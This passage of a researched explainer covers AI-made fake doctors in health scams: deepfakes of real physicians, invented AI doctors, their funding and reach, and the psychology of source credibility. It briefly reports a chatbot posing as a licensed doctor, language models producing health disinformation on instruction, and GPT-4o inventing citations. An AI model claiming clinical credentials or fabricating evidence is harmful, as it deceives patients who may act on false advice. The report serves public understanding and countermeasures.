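# How AI-made fake doctors lend credibility to health misinformation, and what works against them

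## What borrowed credibility is and the forms it takes

Fake medical experts are false doctors, nurses or health scientists used to make health claims. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has made them much easier to create. Sanjay Gupta, a neurosurgeon who reports on medicine for the American broadcaster CNN, has found advertisements in which he appears to promote a breakthrough cure for Alzheimer's disease. The copies of him have become good enough to fool some of his acquaintances, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*.

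Borrowed credibility is trust that a message gains by appearing to come from a person or institution that did not make it or does not exist. In the Gupta advertisement, the seller has done nothing to earn viewers' trust and relies on the trust Gupta has earned over years of reporting. Borrowed credibility does not require AI, and the message does not have to be false. A fake Gupta who advised viewers to keep taking their prescribed tablets would still be using trust that the real Gupta earned.

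*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, defines misinformation as health content that is wrong or misleading by the best evidence of its time, whatever the speaker believes. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone creates or shares to deceive. The same video can be disinformation at one point and misinformation at another. The maker of a fake Gupta advertisement knows that Gupta never spoke the words and is spreading disinformation, while a viewer who believes the video and forwards it to a parent is spreading misinformation. Baydili and colleagues add that a commercial motive does not settle whether a seller intends to deceive. The seller may well believe in the product. The intent behind a fake doctor is usually clearer, because whoever attached the face or the title knew that at least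 that part was untrue.

### Whose trust, and who pays

A **doctor deepfake** is video or audio in which AI makes a real, identifiable doctor appear to say something the doctor never said. The maker uses footage that any working specialist leaves behind, such as a conference talk or a clinic video, to generate the face and clone the voice. Sound alone can be enough. Medical Economics (2026) describes scam calls in which a synthetic voice impersonates a doctor. The maker exploits the trust that one particular doctor has built with patients and colleagues. Malkoç's *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls this "embodied authority transfer", because the face, voice and posture of a recognised physician lend authority to the claim.

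Patients who buy the product lose money and may neglect real treatment. The fakes also harm the doctors they impersonate. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, the main professional body for US doctors, warned in comments to Axios that doctors could face lawsuits from patients harmed by following advice the doctors never gave. He also suspects that the fakes are underreported because doctors find them embarrassing.

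An **invented AI doctor** is an AI-generated person who is presented as a doctor but does not exist. 澎湃新闻's *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI "miracle doctors", describes one called Baba Matryona, supposedly a Siberian village doctor. Her videos drew more than six million views with a "scientific" method for reversing high blood pressure, and her profile linked to a shop that sold hydration powder. The maker of such a character borrows credibility from the medical profession as a whole. Baydili and colleagues also distinguish taking over a real clinician's authority from inventing a source of expertise, and call the apparent credibility that both produce "synthetic authority". Buyers lose the same in either case, but no real doctor has a personal reason to look for Baba Matryona, so exposing her falls to viewers, journalists and the platform.

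A third form puts **a real doctor's name on invented text**, such as an article, a testimonial or a treatment recommendation. This can harm both the doctor and the reader, and principles published by the American Medical Association treat it the same way as a fake video. They would forbid using a physician's identity without consent in AI-made or substantially edited material that wrongly suggests "endorsement, authorship or medical judgment" and would probably mislead a reasonable patient making a health decision.

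Invented text can also borrow credibility from journals. Baydili and colleagues summarise a study in which Linardon and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 citations, 35 referred to publications that do not exist, and 64 of the other 141 contained bibliographic errors. These errors are hallucinations, meaning model output that departs from its sources or from the facts. A person who knowingly presents a hallucinated reference as real evidence is spreading disinformation.

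Some makers of health misinformation copy **a logo or a news format**. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) describes a Facebook advertisement in New Zealand in May 2026 that appeared to show the television journalist Mike McRoberts interviewing Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon, about a product of hers that supposedly reversed glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. The interview never took place. The advertisement borrowed credibility from Perumal's medical knowledge and from the assumption that a journalist had checked the story. A hospital's logo or a health ministry's letterhead also lends credibility, and may do so without a doctor in the picture. This can harm the institution too, because people who discover the fraud may trust its next genuine announcement less.

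Finally, **a chatbot can present itself as a clinician**. Pennsylvania's medical board sent a technology company a cease-and-desist demand after one of its chatbots posed as a doctor licensed in the state, Axios reported. The chatbot borrowed the authority of the licensing system, which put users at risk if they acted on its answers. A model can claim to have a licence without its developer having written that claim, but a developer can also intend the deception. Modi and colleagues instructed five language models to give misleading health answers, and 88 of 100 responses contained disinformation. Baydili and colleagues point out that this is the rate under hostile instructions, not the error rate in normal use. The result does show that a fake adviser can now answer follow-up questions, unlike a recorded advertisement.

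All five forms may also harm people who never see a fake. Think Global Health's *Protecting physicians from AI impostors* argues that patients start to doubt legitimate telehealth messages once synthetic doctors circulate. In Pelley's (2026) *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, Canadian physicians give a similar warning about public trust. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-made misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. They also leave open whether such videos cause distrust, because people who already distrust hospitals may be the ones who seek them out.

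### Sorting by purpose instead

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) sorts the fakes by their makers' purpose. *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026) summarises the categories as product endorsement, disinformation, engagement farming (posting whatever collects views and followers) and phishing (tricking people into handing over personal data or money). This way of sorting is independent of the previous one, since a deepfake of Gupta could serve any of the four purposes, and so could Baba Matryona.

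They also use the word "disinformation" differently. Athni's scheme, as Campbell describes it, lists disinformation as a purpose separate from product endorsement. Under Baydili and colleagues' definition, a forged endorsement of a useless supplement is itself disinformation, since someone made it to deceive. Athni's sense is nearer to propaganda, where the false belief is the goal and no sale follows. Knowing the purpose helps an investigator trace the money, while knowing whose trust the maker took shows who has grounds to complain and which records could expose the fake. Campbell also raises the possibility that a competitor makes the deepfake to ruin the doctor's reputation, in which case the aim is to destroy credibility rather than borrow it.

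### What AI changed

Fake and hired experts sold health products long before AI. In 1946 the maker of Camel cigarettes began to advertise that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette, beside pictures of doctors in white coats. Advertisers could hire actors to play the doctors. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, a paper on a family of medical language models, says that impersonating medical experts already generates billions of dollars in profit, and lists more effective impersonation among the risks of releasing such a model.

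The most distinctive change is that AI can copy the likeness of real people. An actor could play a doctor, but could not pass for a particular surgeon to that surgeon's patients. In 2021, *Strategies to counter disinformation for healthcare practitioners and policymakers* described convincing deepfakes as work for professional visual-effects designers and actors, and noted that nobody had yet targeted the medical community with them. By 2026, doctors' professional bodies were asking for laws against deepfakes.

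The cost of making a fake doctor fell along with the skill required. SmarterArticles describes the barrier as measured "in dollars and minutes". That is a blogger's impression, not a price survey, but research points the same way. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites work on the growing realism and automation of deepfake tools, and adds that they can be paired with a language model that writes the script, so one person can produce both the false medical story and the fake clinician who tells it.

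Menz and colleagues used a publicly available language model to write 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, more than 17,000 words in all, in 65 minutes. They used other tools to make 20 realistic images in under two minutes. In later tests, the same group generated texts aimed at different demographic groups, with made-up testimonials from patients and clinicians. Baydili and colleagues, who report both studies, caution that articles produced this quickly may still find no readers.

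There is weaker evidence that AI has increased the number of languages these operators work in. Language models translate and rewrite easily, so one script can serve several markets. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, found 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that shared supposed health advice and had more than 81.5 million followers between them. This shows that the trade runs in two languages, but not how many languages the same operators would have managed without AI.

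### Four statements about a video

To protect its users, a platform can tell them four different things about a health video, and people often confuse them. An AI label, a notice that AI made or altered the content, supports the statement "AI made this". So does a watermark, a machine-readable signal hidden in AI output for a detector to recognise later. A warning or a correction supports "this is false". A provenance record, signed data attached to a file about who or what made it and how it was edited, supports "this file came from X". A verified-doctor badge, which a platform grants after checking an account holder's medical licence, supports "this person is a licensed doctor".

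The statements come apart as soon as one applies them to particular videos:

| Health video | Did AI make it? | Is the claim false? | Does it come from the person shown? | Is the person shown a licensed doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor deepfake selling a false cure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctor deepfake giving sound advice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Invented AI doctor selling a false cure | Yes | Yes | No such person | No |
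| Clinic's own video with its doctor's cloned voice, used with consent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real doctor filming a mistaken claim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clinic's video is a realistic example, since Sun and colleagues have compared ordinary patient education with versions that use a cloned voice, either the physician's or the patient's own. An AI label would be accurate on both the scam and the clinic's video, but it would be missing from the last video, whose claim is wrong. For fake experts, Baydili and colleagues therefore ask for two checks, one on whether science supports the claim and one on whether the claim comes from the person named. Proving that a video impersonates someone does not prove that every medical statement in it is false.

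Gupta is a real doctor, so a suspicious viewer who looks him up will find him and may trust the fake more. A licence check exposes an invented doctor at once, but it exposes a deepfake of a real doctor only if it ties the licence to the account that posted the video. Platform verification badges are no substitute for that check. Baba Matryona's account had a blue tick from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. 澎湃新闻 reports that 25 Instagram accounts identified by Maldita.es, in which AI-generated characters posed as health advisers, also had one.

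### Discernment

To find out whether any of these statements helps, researchers need a measure that does not improve when people simply become more suspicious of everything. One such measure is discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones. Suppose volunteers rate a mixture of true and false health posts from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), and give the true posts an average of 5.0 and the false posts 3.5. Their discernment is 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5. If they then take a short lesson on fake doctors, and their rating of false posts falls to 2.9 while their rating of true posts stays at 5.0, discernment rises to 2.1, and the lesson has taught them to tell the two apart better.

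Now suppose the rating of true posts also falls, to 4.4. Discernment is then 4.4 − 2.9 = 1.5, the same as at the start. A researcher who tested only false posts would see the same drop of 0.6 in both cases and report the same success. But in the second case the volunteers have only become warier of all posts, including one from a real doctor urging them to have a lump examined.

Discernment can also rise while people come to trust sound medical advice less. If belief in false posts dropped to 2.0 and belief in true posts dropped to 4.4, discernment would rise to 2.4, the best result of the three. A study of a countermeasure therefore needs to report the averages for true and false items separately, as well as the difference between them.

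## How fake-doctor operations find an audience and earn money

Most of the evidence about the business behind fake medical experts comes from journalists and fact-checkers. They usually start with a suspicious video and try to trace it, through the account that posted it and the link in its profile, to whoever collects the money. They often cannot trace it that far, but several cases are complete enough to show how an operator obtains a face, writes a script, reaches viewers and gets paid.

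### Obtaining a face

The maker of a doctor deepfake starts with real footage. David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor and University of Liverpool professor, spoke at a conference of the government agency Public Health England about the health divide between the north and south of the country. Someone altered the recording to make him appear to discuss "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which women who get too hot at night stick one leg out of bed. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact report in *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) that the clip came from a TikTok account that specialised in such videos.

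The same account carried altered footage of Taylor-Robinson before a parliamentary committee and eight fakes of Duncan Selbie, the agency's former chief executive. The Selbie fakes seem to come from a talk at the same conference, so the maker probably found the two men together. Another video appeared to show the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich explaining the menopause in a mixture of American and British accents. Neither a children's doctor nor an economist has special standing on the menopause, so the maker seems to have cared more about clear footage of a confident speaker than about the speaker's field.

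Health podcasts supply a lot of this footage. Full Fact found TikTok fakes of three American academics who had appeared on such podcasts, and all three confirmed that the videos were false. Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with more than five million TikTok followers, recognised the purple background of an advertisement in which he seemed to recommend a supplement. The footage came from a podcast about endometriosis recorded two years earlier, according to EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'*. Makers also reuse the same famous faces. *Hirschhausen-Deepfakes* (Wannenmacher, 2026) cites a count by the consumer-warning service Watchlist Internet of about 4,700 AI fakes in which the German doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen recommends miracle remedies.

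An invented AI doctor needs only a name and a picture. Sumter's blog investigation, *This is Medical Advice*, tracked 150 YouTube channels aimed at older people and studied one closely. Its presenter is a fictional cardiac surgeon called Dr Claire Whitmore. A real doctor with a similar name works at a prestigious university, and some commenters who had looked her up defended the channel as genuine. Sumter at first suspected that the makers had chosen the similar name deliberately, then asked ChatGPT a hundred times for a convincing name for such a character. "Claire" came up 19% of the time, "Whitmore" 23% and the two together 7%, so the makers may have used a name that the model generated.

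Operators can also replace a persona at no cost. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) describes an account that now belongs to a "Dr Marlon Campbell". Within six months, it went from videos of a lemon in a white coat to a doctor with Asian features, and then to a Black American doctor.

A real doctor may be behind an invented name. Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* describes "Dr. Kim Bado", a supposed surgeon whose name appeared on books and on a network of accounts with AI-made health videos. Reporters found that a real doctor was using the pseudonym, which a licence search for Bado would not have revealed.

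### Writing the script

The scripts tend to open with a complaint that many viewers will recognise. A fake of the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis says that poor sleep and cravings are a sign of "too much sugar in your body". Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) points out that these symptoms occur with many conditions. Because they are so common, plenty of viewers will feel that the doctor has described them. One person commented "Exactly what I'm going through" under the thermometer-leg video.

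Videos that promote a product do so at the end. The fake Taylor-Robinson recommended a probiotic with "ten science-backed plant extracts", said women he worked with slept better within weeks, and directed viewers to a link in his profile. He then asked husbands to share the video. The fake Rajan listed symptoms of high cortisol, a stress hormone, then recommended moringa capsules and mentioned a half-price spring sale.

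Longer videos need evidence, and some operators use made-up studies. Sumter transcribed 101 Whitmore videos and checked the 235 studies the videos cited by name or journal. Only 28 (12%) exist. The most popular video, with 1.1 million views, argues that high blood pressure is good for older people and relies on four studies. Three do not exist. The fourth, SPRINT, is a real trial of nearly 10,000 people that contradicts the video. Among people over 75, aiming for a systolic pressure of 120 instead of 140 cut the risk of death by about a third.

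Language models often invent references by mistake, as the previous section described, but Sumter also collected prompts, shared among operators of such channels, that explicitly ask the model for fictional studies and patients. Sumter cannot prove that the makers of Dr Whitmore used these prompts, but Dr Whitmore's videos do mention 281 patients, including 36 named Margaret.

Many of these patients either followed their own doctor's advice and came to harm or ignored it and thrived. Their stories take up nearly 17 minutes of the 44-minute blood-pressure video. Some viewers seem to have acted on such stories. A 72-year-old man with diabetes commented on the channel's videos over three months, and in his last comment he said he had halved his blood pressure tablets and stopped taking his statins. Sumter read about 15,000 comments and found others like this. Comments cannot establish what anyone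 did or what happened to their health, but they are among the few signs of harm that outsiders can see.

### Reaching viewers

An operator can reach viewers for free through a platform's recommendations or pay for advertisements. The thermometer-leg video spread without any sign of paid promotion. It had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 2,878 bookmarks when TikTok banned the account, weeks after the first complaint. None of the other fakes Full Fact identified on the account matched those figures.

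Recommendations can also build a very large audience quickly. Maldita.es followed 25 Instagram accounts whose AI-generated presenters call themselves doctors. By July 2026 the accounts had 3.6 million followers and 397 million views between them, although 96% were less than a year old. One video, in which a "Dr Huang" claims that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice dissolve kidney stones in three days, had 49 million of those views. Several accounts had more than 200 times as many views as followers, and Maldita.es concludes that they could not have reached so many people without Instagram's recommendation system.

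The operators encourage this by asking viewers to react. On Facebook, a "Dr Alejandro Gómez", whose video carries a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools, claims that four fruits starve cancer cells and offers an e-book to anyone who comments "NATURAL". Maldita.es found that the comment section filled up with that word. Each comment signals to the recommendation system that the video is popular, and shows the operator who is interested. A few accounts also have a mark of official approval, Meta's blue badge. Maldita.es' own count was three of the 25 Instagram accounts, although the Chinese report cited in the previous section said all of them had it.

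That investigation, published in September 2026, covered the 232 English and Spanish Facebook accounts mentioned earlier, which have 81.5 million followers. Maldita.es selected them because they posted AI-made health content under the guise of doctors, grandparents or healers. In 36.2% of them, or about 84 accounts, the videos feature AI-generated characters posing as doctors. By a separate count, 37 accounts present themselves as doctors in their profile picture, name or biography. Of these, 29 are in Spanish, and 41% of those 29 had published unsupported claims about cancer.

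The total of 81.5 million followers overstates the audience for fake doctors on Facebook, because it includes the followers of accounts with no doctors in them and counts anyone who follows five of the accounts five times. Maldita.es looked only at accounts that already posted AI-made material, so the 36.2% does not apply to health accounts on Facebook in general.

Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, searched TikTok for "doctor advice" and followed the platform's suggestions of similar accounts. In a few hours it found 18 accounts with AI-made doctors. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had drawn more than 14 million views. The accounts generally did not label their videos as AI-made, although TikTok requires it. Some copied real doctors, including two orthopaedic surgeons who present a podcast, and in one video the fake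 surgeon still wore a cap with the podcast's logo.

This method can show how easily a user could come across such accounts, but it is a poor measure of how common they are, because TikTok suggests accounts that resemble those already found. Similar names and profile pictures across the 18 accounts might mean that one operator ran several of them. They might also mean that operators copy one another, as Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* warns. By January 2026, Indicator, which investigates online deception, had found more than two dozen accounts with synthetic clinicians on five platforms, with a combined 8.5 million followers. Some of these accounts may also be in the other samples, so the totals cannot be added together.

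### Getting paid

Operators have four main ways to turn this attention into money.

| Way of earning | Who pays | When the money arrives | What the operator needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate commission | A seller, who shares the price of each sale | After a viewer buys | An account and a link to the seller's shop |
| Direct sales through paid advertising | The buyer | After a viewer buys | A product and money for advertisements |
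| Platform payments for views | The platform | As views add up, even if nobody buys | A large audience and a place in the payment scheme |
| Resale of the account | Another operator | Once, when the account changes hands | Followers |

**Affiliate commission** is a payment to people who send customers to a shop. The seller gives each person a link with a personal code to track the sales they bring in. The profile link under the Taylor-Robinson fakes led to Wellness Nest, an American supplement company that pays affiliate commission. Full Fact also found apparent deepfakes on Facebook and X that linked to the company, and some of the links it examined contained what looks like a referral code.

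It is not known whether anyone earned a commission from the fakes. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. The company had earlier said that it never used AI-generated content and that it asked affiliates to take down posts that broke its rules, but that a small team could not monitor affiliates around the world. It did not answer when Full Fact asked whether the links belonged to its programme or had produced sales. Full Fact also asked about a blog it had found that explained how to earn money from the company with deepfakes, and the company did not answer.

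The arrangement makes it hard to establish who is responsible, because a seller can profit from a fake without having made or ordered it. Full Fact's investigation was likely to find more fakes connected with Wellness Nest than with other sellers, because it began with one professor's complaint and continued with searches for links to that company.

Sales commissions can also fund AI-made personas on a larger scale. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* covers a lawsuit over the supplement brand Rosabella, in which a group of YouTubers in their twenties made many AI-generated influencers and earned commission on their sales, largely to elderly people. Not all the characters were doctors. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* reports that The New York Times found hundreds of advertisements with AI-made doctors,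 healers and wellness influencers, many apparently aimed at older women. One older woman with an autoimmune condition bought a Rosabella product.

**Direct sales through paid advertising** require money up front, but the advertiser does not have to wait for a recommendation system to pick up a video. A single sale can be substantial. Karkos (2026) reports in *Hirschhausen als Lockvogel für Betrüger* that a Berlin pensioner paid €236 for drops advertised with a deepfake of Hirschhausen.

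The largest documented case involves Kilo grupė, a company in Vilnius, Lithuania, that launches and invests in health apps, diet programmes and supplements. Indicator and six partner newsrooms published their investigation in December 2026. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) traces one advertisement, which Meta showed more than 76,000 times in the European Union in 2025. Its headline read "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits", but its text cited a gynaecologist named Miranda Harris. People who clicked on it reached an article credited to Alexandra Pierce, MD, which quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist. None of these doctors exists, but all of them were presented as recommending Beyond Body, a real diet app.

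Eight in ten of the advertisements led to websites that looked like health news, according to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*. A sceptical reader who clicked through to check the first doctor would often find several more doctors who agreed. Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026), the Spanish part of the investigation, found that the apps' supposedly personalised plans were identical, and Silverman reports complaints about misleading subscription charges.

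The reporters found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts, and more than 90 Facebook pages that ran the advertisements. They analysed over 30,000 advertisements, which Meta had shown more than 400 million times in the EU between June 2025 and June 2026. Maldita.es gives a similar total, 443 million, but for advertisements that ran from October 2024 to June 2026, so the total is more certain than the dates. Both figures count how often the advertisements were shown, not how many people saw them. The number of advertisements in a country is also a poor guide to the size of their audience. About 22,600 ran in Spain, more than in any other European country, and were shown 68 million times. *Falsi medici, profitti reali* (Fontana, 2026) gives nearly 90 million showings for Italy.

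AI made only some of these doctors. For example, more than 3,000 of the advertisements quoted "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who was presented as an endocrinologist and shown with at least 40 different faces. Indicator describes many of the pictures as AI-generated, stock photographs or impossible to verify. The reporters established that the more than 70 experts were fake, but not that all of them were AI-made, since a fake expert can also be created with a stock photograph and an invented name. Companies in the network also used the names and pictures of real doctors without permission.

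The €404.3 million reported in headlines is Kilo's total revenue for 2025, not its revenue from fake doctors. Kilo spent €221.5 million on marketing that year. Indicator estimates that the advertisements in the sample cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, a few per cent of that. But the sample is far from complete. Seven Kilo-linked pages alone had run more than 135,000 advertisements, and Meta does not publish comparable figures for the United States, which former employees called the main market. Fontana reports that Kilo's largest shareholder, Tadas Burgaila, has said early advertising brought in twice what it cost. Kilo's accounts do not show how much of that return depended on the fake doctors.

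After the reporters began sending questions, Kilo withdrew five products and announced new rules on synthetic content and an internal audit of its marketing. The day after publication, Lithuania's consumer protection authority said the case might show signs of fraud, according to 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“*.

**Platform payments for views** let accounts earn money without selling a product. Most of the 18 TikTok accounts Science Feedback found did not openly sell anything. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for videos longer than a minute from accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Several of the accounts had many times the required followers, and the videos Science Feedback analysed were long enough. They therefore look eligible, but this does not prove that TikTok paid them. The programme's rules exclude accounts that break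 TikTok's guidelines, as Maldita.es (2026) noted in a report on other AI-made videos.

The sums on YouTube can be larger. Medical videos there can earn up to $10–20 per thousand views, according to Sumter. The Whitmore channel had seven million views in its first six months, which at those rates would bring in $70,000 to $140,000. This estimate uses general rates and assumes that YouTube ran advertisements on all the videos. The operators also sold an $89 e-book through the channel that tells readers with signs of heart failure to turn at once to chapter 6, which does not exist.

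These rates help explain why operators want recommendations so badly. Indicator's cost estimate for the Kilo advertisements works out at about $10–17 per thousand showings, so the seller pays roughly what the owner of a successful channel earns for showing people a fake doctor. A glimpse of an advertisement is worth less to a platform than a viewer who watches a half-hour video.

**Resale** is the least documented of the four for fake doctors. Science Feedback suggests it as a motive for accounts that sell nothing, because buyers can use a large following for scams or political influence. Dan Halpin, a cyber fraud investigator, made a similar point to AAP FactCheck in *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook*. Both are informed guesses about motive, and neither source traces a fake-doctor account to a buyer.

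*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 online marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, but the total was more than $64 million, an average of nearly $1,700, so a minority of accounts must be priced far above the rest. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, counted more than 2,000 TikTok accounts for sale in a single WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. TikTok forbids such sales. Neither study is about health. The closest parallel is an earlier Maldita.es investigation of AI-made videos of protests that never took place. The makers wanted followers and TikTok payments, and in some cases sold the accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok*.

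Commission and direct sales depend on viewers trusting the doctor enough to buy. Resale and payments for views require only that people watch or follow, so a video can earn money even from viewers who think it is nonsense. A platform that blocked every shop link would therefore cut off only part of the income.

### How common fake doctors are

The totals above come from investigators who went looking for fakes, so they don't show what share of health content the fakes make up. Only a few counts also give the number of items checked. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo checked 3,731 health advertisements on Instagram, Facebook and YouTube and found AI-made fake doctors in 695 of them (18.6%), according to CNHI, an American newspaper group. All of the advertisements came from three supplement companies, so the figure applies only to those companies. In Sumter's sample, 74% of the 150 YouTube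 channels pose as medical professionals, but Sumter had chosen channels that already looked inauthentic.

Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, analysed 1,198 TikTok videos in 2026 and found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos. The Next Web reported the result in *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'*, but the 40% covers AI-generated content of every kind, including voice-overs and cartoons with no fake doctor. TikTok objected that the agency had commercial interests and that the findings did not reflect the platform accurately. The choice of videos matters at least as much as the agency's motives, since the share was 84% among videos that came up in searches for "health tips".

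## Why medical credentials make a false claim more believable

An operator who earns commission or sells directly needs viewers to believe the doctor. Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. The usual definitions of expertise and trustworthiness go back to Carl Hovland and his colleagues in the early 1950s. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026) quote them in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, a review of research on health claims on social media. Expertise is the extent to which people see a speaker as "a source of valid assertions". Trustworthiness is their confidence that the speaker intends to tell them what he or she thinks is true.

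An audience may see someone as expert but not trustworthy, or the reverse. Patients might think that a cardiologist with shares in a drug company is expert but not trustworthy, and that a kind neighbour is trustworthy but not expert. Both definitions describe the audience's impressions. Simmonds and colleagues also use a definition of actual expertise, which is holding more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do. An impostor can do without actual expertise as long as the audience still has the impression of it.

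### The same article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the effect of changing only the name of an article's supposed source. They wrote articles for and against four propositions then in the news, including that shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription. Some students read that the antihistamine article came from a medical journal, which 94.7% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to a mass-market picture magazine, which 5.9% trusted. For an article on atomic submarines, the two sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

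The students, taking a history course at Yale, gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 who were present all three times. Each read four articles, for a total of 244 readings, half of them attributed to a trusted source.

Hovland and Weiss found that students' opinions moved towards an article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of readings when the source was trusted, and 6.6% when it was distrusted. These figures subtract the readings that moved opinion away from the conclusion. The gap was smaller on the one medical topic, 22.6% against 13.3%, but each of those figures rests on only about 30 readings. On the future of cinemas, the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive.

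Students learned about as much from both versions, correctly answering an average of 3.36 out of four questions after reading a trusted source and 3.26 after a distrusted one. However, the source's name did affect whether they accepted the argument.

After four weeks the gap had disappeared. Agreement had fallen by 10.7 points when the source was trusted and risen by 7.4 points when it was distrusted, leaving both at roughly 12–14%. The delayed rise is known as the **sleeper effect**. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers forget the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but that their objection to a bad source fades faster than their memory of the content. A student who had dismissed an argument because it came from *Pravda* might remember the argument a month later without thinking of its source.

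*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of fake-news warnings, describes the same process when people learn the reason for doubt after the message. They see a story, then a notice that it is disputed, and over time they stop connecting the two. Similarly, a viewer who learns that a doctor in a video was fake might still remember weeks later the claim that lemon juice dissolves kidney stones, but not why it was doubtful. This is an inference, since neither experiment used a fake doctor.

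Hovland and Weiss also acknowledged that they compared trusted sources with distrusted ones but had no group that read the articles without a named source. Their 16-point difference could therefore come from respected names adding belief, disreputable names reducing it, or both. Only the increase from a respected name is relevant to fake doctors.

### How much a credible source adds

Later researchers repeated the comparison many times, and *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of data from 4,502 participants. Immediately after the message, people who got it from a credible source agreed with it more than people who got it from a non-credible one, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. At that size of gap, a typical person in the credible-source group agreed with the message more than about 64% of the other group. About two weeks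 later, the gap had fallen to 0.21 standard deviations.

These averages hide large differences between audiences:

| What the audience brings to the message | *d* immediately | *d* later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| An existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| An existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

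A source matters most to people who have no opinion on a topic and know little about it. Many viewers of fake doctors must be in that position, since few people have a view on whether moringa capsules lower cortisol before a surgeon on TikTok mentions it. The effect of a credible source also fades fastest in this group, shrinking by more than half in two weeks.

An operator can make up for that by posting again. In one of the experiments in the analysis, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the source before asking for their opinions again three weeks later. The effect size (*d*) was 0.75 among those participants and 0.02 among the rest. Someone who follows a fake doctor's channel gets a reminder with every new video, although an experiment with one reminder does not closely resemble a daily feed.

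Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which participants had not noticed the difference in credibility, so their figures describe the effect of credentials that people notice. Online, people may not notice them. Simmonds and colleagues combined 16 comparisons from experiments on health claims in social media and found that experts were only slightly more persuasive than ordinary users. The effect was 0.20 on a scale much like *d*, and plausible values ranged from almost nothing (0.009) to 0.387. Institutions such as health agencies were no more persuasive than individual doctors.

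This estimate is closer to what an operator gains from a title, because it compares the expert with an ordinary user, not with a source that people distrust. But results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. In one study, 873 people watched TikTok videos about the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, and those who heard it from a medical expert were more likely to accept it. The expert also cited scientific evidence, while the ordinary user told a personal story, so the title may not explain the whole difference. In another study, 956 people who watched a TikTok video about depression and suicide found a clinical psychologist in business clothes less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom, and a scientific reference did not help the psychologist.

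Simmonds and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small average effect. Patients and carers know things about living with an illness that doctors may not, and people seem to value that. Some users may doubt that anyone online is the expert they say they are. Others may not look at who is speaking.

A medical title may be more persuasive when other signs also suggest credibility. In an experiment with 63 people, a doctor's tweets persuaded more than a layperson's when the account had many followers, and less when it had few. This effect would help fake doctors with large Instagram followings. But the experiment was small, and two larger ones found no interaction between expertise and the number of likes.

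### Two accounts of the shortcut

Two theories explain why a source sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. The **elaboration likelihood model**, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think through the arguments, which the model calls "elaboration". On the peripheral route, they rely on something outside the arguments, such as the speaker's reputation. People take the central route if they are both motivated and able to think the arguments through.

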